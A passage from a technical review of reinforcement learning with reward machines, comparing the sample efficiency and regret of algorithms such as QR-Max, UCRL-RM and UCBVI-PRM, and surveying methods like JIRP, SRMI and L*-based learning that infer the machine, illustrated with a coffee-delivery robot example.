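times as many visits as QR-Max. The size of the grid cancels out. The 30-seed series covers five tasks on three maps, so it allows a direct check. Here Q leaves out final states, where the episode is over.

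| Task | Q | Predicted ratio | Measured on 12×9, 12×12, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.6, 2.0 |
| Deliver mail | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 4 | 3.9 | 5.1, 5.1, 3.5 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 4 | 3.9 | 3.4, 3.2, 4.4 |
| Long errand | 8 | 7.6 | 7.5, 8.7, 9.9 |

The agreement is good for such a simple count. The saving of "roughly an order of magnitude" over R-Max that Trapasso and colleagues report is typical only of the longest task. For a single delivery, the factor is about 2.

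The full PAC bound is a much worse guide to how many steps QR-Max takes. On the 12×9 map, the long errand requires at most 17,712 useful visits, and QR-Max took about two steps per visit, while the theorem allows roughly 10,600 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Comparing bounds for different algorithms is just as misleading. Trapasso and colleagues calculate from the bounds that QR-Max should need about a billion times fewer samples than UCBVI on a 15×15 grid with eight machine states, although the UCBVI formula they give yields a factor of about five million. The measured factor was between 9 and 13.

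### Why QR-MaxRM was faster on longer errands

Strangely, QR-MaxRM, which knows the machine's rules, learned faster as the task got harder. In the 30-seed series on the 12×9 map, it needed 10,964 steps to learn to deliver coffee, 6,087 for coffee and mail, and 4,107 for the long errand.

Replayed copies probably count towards the threshold of 39 visits, so with eight machine states a pair would become "known" after 5 real visits. The totals fit this explanation, since trying all 432 cell-action pairs 39 times would have taken the robot 16,848 steps, and 4,107 steps allow fewer than 10 tries per pair.

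Trapasso and colleagues say that training time grows roughly in proportion to the threshold. Scaling QR-Max's results down to the smaller number of real visits gives about 15,600, 7,800 and 4,900 steps for the same three tasks. QR-MaxRM needed 16% to 30% fewer steps than that, which may be the true benefit of knowing the rules. If so, QR-Max could close the rest of the gap by using a lower threshold. On these maps, 39 visits seem to be more than the task requires.

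R-MaxRM, which runs R-Max on the product with replay, allows a cleaner comparison with QR-Max. It keeps a separate count for each machine state, so a real move adds only one visit to each count. It needed 28,682 steps for coffee and mail and 30,238 for the long errand, slightly fewer than QR-Max on both tasks. So if the agent has the rules, replay lets ordinary R-Max share movement data about as well as QR-Max does, though QR-Max has the advantage of not needing the rules.

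### Two coffee machines

The last row of the results table comes from a maze with two coffee machines. Bringing coffee to the office earns a reward of 1 if it comes from the nearer machine and 1,000 if it comes from the farther one. The best route takes 57 steps, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the farther machine's coffee is worth about 2.7 at the start, which is still more than the nearer machine's coffee can be worth.

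QRM needed 9.9 million steps to find this out, nearly 500 times as many as QR-Max. From early on, whenever the robot entered the office, replay let QRM calculate that the same move with the better coffee would have earned 1,000. But replay gave it no information about where the better coffee was. Once QRM had learned to use the nearer machine, the robot went elsewhere only through random actions and slips. With four directions and a 10% rate of random actions, the chance of choosing four particular moves in a row that differ from the learned policy is about one in 2.6 million.

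Trapasso and colleagues write that UCBVI also remained trapped at the nearer machine for a long time, but the problem was much milder in their results, where it needed 80,000 to 101,000 steps, about the same as R-Max. On this map, optimism mattered far more than knowledge of the machine. All of these algorithms treat unexplored places as potentially valuable, so they eventually search the rest of the maze.

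Bucket-QR-Max, the version of QR-Max for continuous observations, came close to optimal after about 50 episodes on variants of OfficeWorld and Frozen Lake, two small grid environments. A deep Q-network, the standard neural-network form of Q-learning, needed more than 500 episodes.

### Regret on chains, rooms and warehouses

In their 2023 paper, Bourel and colleagues tested UCRL-RM, their algorithm for continuing tasks with known deterministic machines. The baselines, which ran on the product process, were UCRL2, its Bernstein version UCRL2B, and the Thompson sampling algorithm TSDE. The tasks were to touch both ends of a 6-state RiverSwim, patrol three corners of a two-room grid, and patrol four corners of a four-room grid. Each result is an average over 100 or 200 runs of 100,000 to a million steps each.

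Both variants of UCRL-RM had clearly lower regret than every baseline on all three tasks. On the short river, the baselines had hardly begun to learn after 100,000 steps. The regret bounds may partly explain this. Without constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound for this river is about $334\sqrt T$, which is larger than $T$ until about 112,000 steps. Removing the factor $Q=2$ lowers that point to about 28,000 steps.

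The Bernstein variant, UCRL-RM-B, has the better bound for large T, but the simpler UCRL-RM-L1 did better in the rooms. Part of the reason is that planning with Bernstein intervals often failed to converge, so Bourel and colleagues usually stopped it after 100 rounds. They did the same on a 20-state river, where both Bernstein algorithms performed badly and UCRL2B collected almost no reward until the end of the run.

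Lin and Zhang compared UCBVI-PRM with both variants of UCRL-RM on rivers of 5, 10 and 15 states, with episodes of 10, 20 and 30 steps. The algorithms performed similarly on the shortest river, but UCBVI-PRM's advantage grew as the rivers and episodes got longer, which fits its smaller dependence on H. In the warehouse, where the machine is probabilistic, the only baseline was UCBVI on the product. UCBVI-PRM had lower regret on all three grid sizes, and the margin again grew with size. Each result is an average over 16 runs.

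These runs used far less optimism than the theorem requires. Lin and Zhang tried six bonus sizes for each algorithm, and the smallest, 0.001 times the theoretical bonus, worked best for both UCBVI-PRM and UCBVI. It worked best because the theoretical bonus stays large for many visits. After N visits to a pair, the part of the bonus that covers rare outcomes is $14H\iota/(3N)$. If $\iota$ is 20, this part alone exceeds the maximum value H for the first 93 visits. With the smaller bonus, the agent explores much less, but the regret theorem no longer applies.

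The tuning also complicates the comparison with UCRL-RM. UCRL-RM's confidence intervals worked best at 0.5 and 0.1 times their theoretical width, and planning did not converge if they were any narrower. Some of UCBVI-PRM's lead may therefore come from being able to reduce its optimism further. UCRL-RM was also designed for tasks that never restart, while these restart every few steps.

### Rewarding progress through the automaton

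An agent that knows the machine can also receive extra reward for progress through it. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP, compute a value for each of its states, and use these values for potential-based reward shaping. This adds $\gamma\Phi(q')-\Phi(q)$ to the reward of each step from machine state $q$ to $q'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each machine state. The extra terms cancel along a trajectory, so the optimal policy stays the same.

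Using the negative of the value as $\Phi$ has awkward results. In the coffee task, the robot gets a bonus of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee and 1 for breaking one afterwards, because $\Phi$ has to be zero in all final states, good or bad. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on grids, but it made every method worse when one network had to learn ten tasks in a continuous world of moving balls.

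*Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) introduces DRL², a version for goals without a deadline. DRL² starts from an automaton for the formula and initially treats every possible transition from a state, including staying there, as equally likely. It then computes how valuable each automaton state would be to an agent that moved at random in this way. It updates the probabilities from real transitions as they occur.

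For example, suppose the robot must get coffee, then go to the office, and never enter the stairwell. The automaton has the states NOTHING, COFFEE, DONE and FAILED. From NOTHING, the robot can stay, advance or fail, each with an assumed probability of 1/3. DRL² counts a reward of 1 for every step in DONE and discounts only those steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values are

$$V(\text{DONE})=\frac{1}{1-0.99/2}\approx1.98,\qquad V(\text{COFFEE})\approx0.99,\qquad V(\text{NOTHING})\approx0.50,$$

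and FAILED has value 0. Getting coffee therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, reaching the office with it earns 0.97, and entering the stairwell costs 0.5 or 0.99. Without a way to fail, the three remaining states would have the same value and coffee would earn no bonus. For such formulas, Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary failure state.

The simulations on deterministic grids combined DRL² with Q-learning. The tasks were to follow a corridor without leaving it, to visit zones in order, and to repeat such a tour forever. The agent learned faster with DRL² than with replay, a bonus for rarely visited automaton states, or Q-learning alone, and the advantage grew as the tasks got harder. From the start, DRL² discourages the agent from leaving the corridor, while replay gives the agent no reason to avoid the forbidden area.

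Bagatella and colleagues also trained neural networks to control a robot arm, HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The results were much noisier. DRL² was about as good as the stronger baselines on the easier tasks and probably better on the harder ones. Replay worked less well than on grids. This may be because it creates combinations of environment state and machine state that can never occur, such as standing at the coffee machine in the state NOTHING, and a network generalises from these to real situations.

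DRL² has no regret or PAC guarantee, and it gives a bonus only when the automaton changes state. In the maze with two coffee machines, the bonus could reward the robot for finding the better machine but would not help it search before then. QR-Max searches cell by cell, which works on 225 cells but not for a robot with 12 joints. None of these simulations combines guidance from the automaton with a systematic search of a large environment.

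### Misread events

All these algorithms require a correct machine and an accurate event detector, a requirement that Bagatella and colleagues call perhaps the most important limitation of their method. The simulations provide both, so they cannot show what happens when the detector makes mistakes.

The algorithms' rules suggest that some would perform badly if the detector made errors. Suppose the detector misses the coffee machine on one visit in ten, and the display follows the detector. With its threshold of one observation per machine reaction, QR-Max would permanently record this coffee machine as having no effect in 10% of runs. Raising the threshold to 39 would let it average over the errors, but its predicted saving over R-Max on the long errand would fall from 7.6 to 2.7. Replay turns one misread event into a wrong update for every machine state that the event affects.

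Averaging does not solve the whole problem either. If the reward depends on whether the robot really has coffee, a wrong display leaves part of the machine's state hidden, and the robot has to infer that part from its history.

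## Simulations in which the agent must infer the machine

An agent that has to infer the machine needs varied episodes, because two machines may differ only on histories the agent has not yet produced. But the agent also uses its current guess at the machine to decide where to go, so a wrong guess can lead it away from the episodes that would disprove that guess.

In most of the simulations below, the agent observes its cell, the events and the reward, but not the machine's state or rules. The PAC results for hidden automata mostly avoid the circular problem, because the agent explores at random or the recorded data are assumed to separate the hidden states. The simulated algorithms instead learn the machine and the policy together, and they are usually guaranteed only to converge in the limit if the agent never stops exploring.

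### A guess that confirms itself

Suppose the coffee-and-mail robot starts without a machine, and its early episodes teach it the following:

| Events in order | Reward at the office |
|---|---|
| office | 0 |
| coffee, office | 0 |
| mail, office | 0 |
| coffee, coffee, office | 0 |
| mail, mail, office | 0 |
| coffee, mail, office | 1 |

The robot adopts the smallest machine that fits these facts. It needs three states, not counting the final one: the start state, a state after coffee, and a state after coffee and then mail, in which the office pays. (The start state and the state after coffee must differ, because a visit to the mail room leads to the paying state from only one of them.)

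If the robot fetches the mail first, the machine cannot be in the state that gives the reward, because mail alone earns nothing. It cannot be in the state after coffee either, because the robot could then earn a reward by visiting the mail room again and going to the office. So it must still be in the start state, as if the robot had no mail. Every three-state machine that fits the table therefore predicts a reward of 0 for mail, coffee, office. The true reward is 1, but predicting it requires a fourth state, and three states are enough to fit the table.

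This mistake makes the errand much longer if the coffee machine is close to the office. If the errand takes 35 steps with coffee first and 21 with mail first, the robot walks 35 steps every time and receives the reward that its machine predicts. Random moves rarely expose the mistake. If the robot stumbles into the mail room on its way to the coffee machine, its machine does not record the visit, so the robot goes back there after getting coffee and again receives the predicted reward. To disprove the machine, the robot has to reach the mail room by accident, get coffee, and then reach the office by accident before it returns to the mail room. If that takes eight particular random moves, and a tenth of all moves are random, it happens about once in 6.6 trillion episodes.

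The robot soon corrects the opposite mistake. A candidate machine that gives a reward for any two pickups fits every row except the two with repeated visits. It predicts a reward for stepping onto the coffee machine twice, so the robot tries that, gets nothing and discards the candidate. An agent that preferred the most promising machine among those that fit its data would mostly make mistakes of this kind. OMS, the algorithm for choosing among candidate memories, does something similar with a fixed list, but the algorithms below do not choose machines this way.

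Gaon and Brafman describe the same problem. Once Q-learning has found a reward, it tends to repeat the rewarded path, so the automaton learner sees few other histories. R-Max tries every action in every environment state, but it isn't designed to try them in different orders.

### Answering questions by acting

In *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2021) let the automaton learner determine which histories the agent should produce. They use L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton through two kinds of queries to a teacher. With a membership query, the learner finds out what rewards a particular sequence of events earns. With an equivalence query, it finds out whether a proposed machine is correct, and the teacher must supply a counterexample if it is not. L* gives two histories separate states when it finds a continuation that earns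 different rewards after each. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the machine and the length of the counterexamples.

The agent answers a membership query by producing the sequence and observing the reward. Because moves can fail, it first computes a strategy that completes the sequence in the fewest steps on average, starting over whenever a wrong event occurs. To do this, it must know the transition probabilities and be able to reset.

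The agent has no one to answer equivalence queries, and membership queries alone do not solve the coffee robot's problem. If the first rewarded sequence L* learns about is coffee, mail, office, it proposes the same wrong three-state machine. Rens and colleagues therefore ask a domain expert for an average reward per step that the agent should be able to reach. If the best average reward predicted under the proposed machine is lower, the agent acts at random until an episode contradicts the machine. Otherwise, it follows the best policy for the machine and returns to L* only if an episode contradicts the machine.

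For the coffee robot, the outcome depends on the expert's number. Ignoring the trip back to the start, the wrong machine predicts 1/35, or about 0.029 per step, while the true optimum is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the expert asks for 0.04, the robot starts a random search and eventually finds the better order. If the number is 0.025, the robot accepts the wrong machine, and if it is 0.06, the robot keeps searching even after finding the correct one.

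Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an agent following its machine's best policy either earns the average reward the machine predicts or finds a contradiction. They also prove that if the expert's value is achievable, the agent eventually has a machine that predicts at least that value. Neither theorem bounds how long this takes.

The experiments used two small grids where the agent fails to move 5% of the time. In one, the agent finds a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it. L* made 835 membership queries on average, and the agent found 509 counterexamples. The number of counterexamples is surprisingly high, because the machine has only five states and, by the paper's own proof, L* should need at most one equivalence query per state. In the other environment, a 5×5 grid with two kinds of marked cells, L* made 850 queries and the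 agent found 248 counterexamples. Here the predicted reward under the first proposed machine was below the expert's 0.15, and the random search that followed soon led to the correct machine. On both grids the method earned clearly more reward than a deep Q-network that received a count of past events but not their order.

### When the agent cannot produce the history it needs

Gaon and Brafman's agents do not know the transition probabilities, so they answer membership queries by trial and error. Gaon and Brafman prove that this method converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action with some minimum probability. The proof assumes that the agent repeats each attempt until it succeeds. In the simulations, the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the sequence as unrewarded, which can give L* a false answer.

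The simulations compared L* with EDSM, a state-merging algorithm that makes no queries. EDSM arranges all recorded histories in a tree and merges branches that look compatible. It has no convergence theorem in this setting. The simulations combined each automaton learner with both Q-learning and R-Max.

L* did much better on a bandit task in which the agent earns a reward by, for example, pulling arm 1 four times and then arm 3. The agent can produce any sequence of pulls, so it can easily answer every query.

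The results were mixed on a 5×5 grid with two stains to clean and two fruits to pick, where actions go wrong 40% of the time. In one task, picking a fruit earned the reward only after the agent had cleaned both stains. R-Max with state merging came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for R-Max with the correct automaton. R-Max with L* made little progress because the agent could rarely produce the sequences that L* needed to test, and L* slowly built a large automaton that fitted only that particular map. In another task, the agent had to pick a fruit right after moving right twice. R-Max with L* reached the optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while R-Max with state merging got stuck on a worse one.

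When both rewards were available, none of the four combinations found the best policy. Gaon and Brafman think finding one reward strongly biases the search for the next. They suggest mixing in some entirely random episodes, or steering the agent towards histories that would help the learner decide which branches to merge, but they tested neither idea.

### Inferring a new machine after each contradiction

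*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) introduced JIRP, which also learns without queries. The agent runs QRM with its current machine. If an episode's rewards differ from the machine's predictions, JIRP stores the episode and infers the smallest machine that fits all stored episodes. This problem is NP-complete in general, and JIRP uses a logic solver to check whether any one-state machine fits, then any two-state machine, and so on.

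JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, and the proof has three main steps:

1. JIRP never deletes a stored episode, so it never returns to a machine that it has rejected.

2. The true machine fits every episode, so the smallest machine that fits is never larger than the true one. Only finitely many machines of that size can make different predictions, so JIRP eventually stops changing its machine.

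3. The agent always makes some random moves, so it eventually produces every event sequence that is possible within an episode. If the last machine were wrong about one of them, that episode would contradict it.

The last step also applies to the coffee robot, but possibly only after trillions of episodes. It also requires episodes long enough to expose any wrong machine, which the theorem sets at $2^{S+1}(Q+1)-1$ steps or more. For the robot's 108 cells and five machine states, that is about $4\times10^{33}$ steps per episode. The formula allows for the worst possible environment, whereas the decisive episode in the coffee example takes only 21 steps.

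For the experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the solver with a faster merging algorithm that may return a larger machine than necessary. The convergence theorem does not cover this version, but it worked well in practice. They ran it ten times on each task. A simulated car learned to obey right-of-way rules within 100,000 steps, while two baselines without a machine earned almost nothing after up to two million. One baseline was Q-learning with a record of which events had occurred. In four tasks on a 9×12 office grid, JIRP found the optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while the baselines reached only 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000. On a 21×21 Minecraft-like grid, JIRP took 400,000 steps.

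These tasks hardly test for self-confirming guesses, because a robot that has found the only rewarded order has no better one to miss. Every office task prescribes a single order, such as coffee, office, coffee, front desk. Of the four Minecraft tasks, only making a stick seems to allow two orders.

### Noisy rewards

JIRP needs noise-free rewards. If the same events earn 0.95 in one episode and 1.05 in another, no deterministic machine fits both. If the events differ slightly, for instance because the robot passed the mail room twice, a machine can fit both rewards by adding states that distinguish the two histories. These extra states only fit the noise, and the machine keeps growing.

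*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; shorter version published in 2022) solves this by letting the machine output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. In stochastic reward machines, unlike in probabilistic reward machines, the next state is deterministic and only the reward is random.

The algorithm, SRMI, requires a known limit on the noise, $\epsilon_c$. A machine fits an episode if every reward is within $\epsilon_c$ of the average the machine predicts. When an episode does not fit, SRMI first tries to repair the machine by shifting its predicted averages. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the contradicting episodes, then re-estimates the averages from every recorded episode that fits the new machine.

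SRMI converges to an optimal policy, provided that the noise does not hide reward differences that affect which policy is optimal. Suppose one outcome gives rewards uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and another gives rewards uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.5 and 0.15, but all rewards from both outcomes are within 0.5 of 0.5, so SRMI may treat the outcomes as the same.

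Setting $\epsilon_c$ too high can also allow a guess that no amount of exploration can contradict. If the coffee errand gives a reward of exactly 0 or 1 and the designer sets $\epsilon_c$ to 0.5, a one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for every visit to the office fits every possible episode.

Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler method that repeats each contradicting episode several times and averages the rewards. In a mining task, the agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and sell the ore at a fluctuating price. SRMI found the optimal policy faster than the averaging method, and JIRP timed out while inferring ever larger machines. In a farming task with random crop conditions, the averaging method got stuck because it needed five repetitions of episodes that rarely recur. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well.

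Another option is to penalise large automata. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) criticises earlier methods for producing large automata even when the reward has a simple structure. It trains a noise-tolerant automaton of limited size to predict rewards, and reports that this outperforms recurrent neural networks, which learn their own representation of the past.

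### Inferring a machine from misread events

Errors in the event detector can make even a correct machine predict the wrong reward. An algorithm that infers a new machine after every contradiction would then discard the correct one.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) adapts JIRP to an agent that is unsure which events its observations correspond to. The most recent method, Prob-IRM by Parac and colleagues, learns machines from noisy detections with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. It looks for the machine that explains as many of the low-uncertainty histories as possible. The agent keeps a probability for each machine state and uses these probabilities to decide when to infer a new machine, so that a single surprising reward need not trigger one, and to add extra rewards that guide learning. In discrete and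 continuous environments, Prob-IRM did about as well as methods with handcrafted machines and better than recurrent networks.

### When the smallest machine remembers too little

If the agent also cannot see all of the environment, a machine that fits the rewards may still leave out information the agent needs. In the cookie task from the section on hidden machines, the agent presses a button and then has to look for the cookie in two rooms. If "ate a cookie" is one of the events, a machine with a single state predicts every reward correctly, but it doesn't record whether there is a cookie or which room the agent has already checked.

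*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, first published in 2019, that looks for the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next. For each pair of machine state and current observation, the method lists every observation that has come next. A machine's score is the sum, over all recorded steps, of the logarithm of the length of the list for that step's pair, and lower is better.

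For example, suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and gone back to the hallway. A machine that tracks this history allows three possibilities for the next room: an empty blue room, a green room with a cookie, or the orange room with the button. A machine without memory allows five, because the blue and green rooms could each be with or without a cookie. The penalty for this step is $\ln 3\approx1.1$ with memory and $\ln 5\approx1.6$ without.

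The agent first takes 200,000 random steps, so no guess about the machine influences its initial data. Afterwards, it searches for a new machine whenever it observes something that is not on the current machine's list. This tests the machine at every step, even when no reward arrives. But a machine with long lists is hard to contradict. After the random steps, the lists of a one-state machine would probably contain nearly everything that can happen, so it would hardly ever trigger a new search. The method therefore relies on finding a good machine from the early data.

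As the amount of data grows without limit, a machine that remembers everything relevant achieves the best possible score. A machine that forgets something relevant can also achieve it, because the score depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. In one example, a hidden force usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes the probabilities but makes no new outcome possible, so the best-scoring machine may not remember whether the agent has pressed it.

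Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on the cookie task and two others with the same layout of rooms. In the symbol task, a symbol shows the agent where to go, and in the key task, the agent needs two keys but can carry only one at a time. The method learned an optimal policy for the cookie task and a nearly optimal one for the symbol task. The key task was harder, and the version that replayed experience for all machine states did considerably better on it than the version without replay. Three algorithms with recurrent networks made little progress on any task, even though the plots show the best of their 30 runs at each point and only the median of 30 runs for the new method.

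### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, return to inferring the smallest machine, but they infer two. A reward machine predicts the reward, and a transition machine predicts the next observation. In their example, the agent needs a key to enter a locked room, has to visit the toilet there, and then earns a reward for sitting on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine tracks only whether the agent has visited the toilet. The transition machine tracks whether the agent has the key, because the door won't open without it.

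Wu and colleagues first infer the transition machine by merging states in a tree of recorded histories. Then they add its state to every observation and infer the reward machine from the extended data. Without this addition, the reward machine also has to account for the doors. They measured the effect of the addition on a random 25×25 grid, where they also left out two steps that simplify the data before merging. One step removes observation-action pairs whose outcome never depends on history, and the other removes events known to leave the machine's state unchanged, such as "nothing happened".

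| Version | Reward machine states (1,000 / 10,000 episodes) | Running time in seconds (1,000 / 10,000 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2 / 2 | 412 / 4,175 |
| Without the transition machine's state | 218 / 15 | 26,977 / 4,253 |
| Without removing history-independent pairs | 2 / 2 | 3,176 / 30,396 |
| Without removing uninformative events | none after 48 hours / 2 | over 172,800 / 65,728 |

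The transition machine had seven states in almost every completed run. Adding its state mattered most when data were scarce, because the algorithm then had too few examples to tell which of the reward machine's extra states were equivalent. With both machines from the full method, an ordinary Q-learning agent found the optimal policy on this grid. On a 4×4 grid, the method took 3.9 seconds, compared with about 5,500 for an earlier method based on integer programming and more than 6,000 for another based on hidden Markov models.

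Wu and colleagues prove that the merging algorithm returns the smallest correct machine in polynomial time if the recorded episodes cover every machine state and transition. Whenever two histories lead to different states, the episodes must also contain evidence that those states behave differently. The coffee robot's six early observations lack this evidence, because none of them shows that the machine's state after mail differs from its start state. More episodes of the same kind would not help, as in the T-maze where the recorded policy always waits. The method works from a fixed set of episodes in a deterministic environment, so it doesn't specify how an agent should collect the missing ones.
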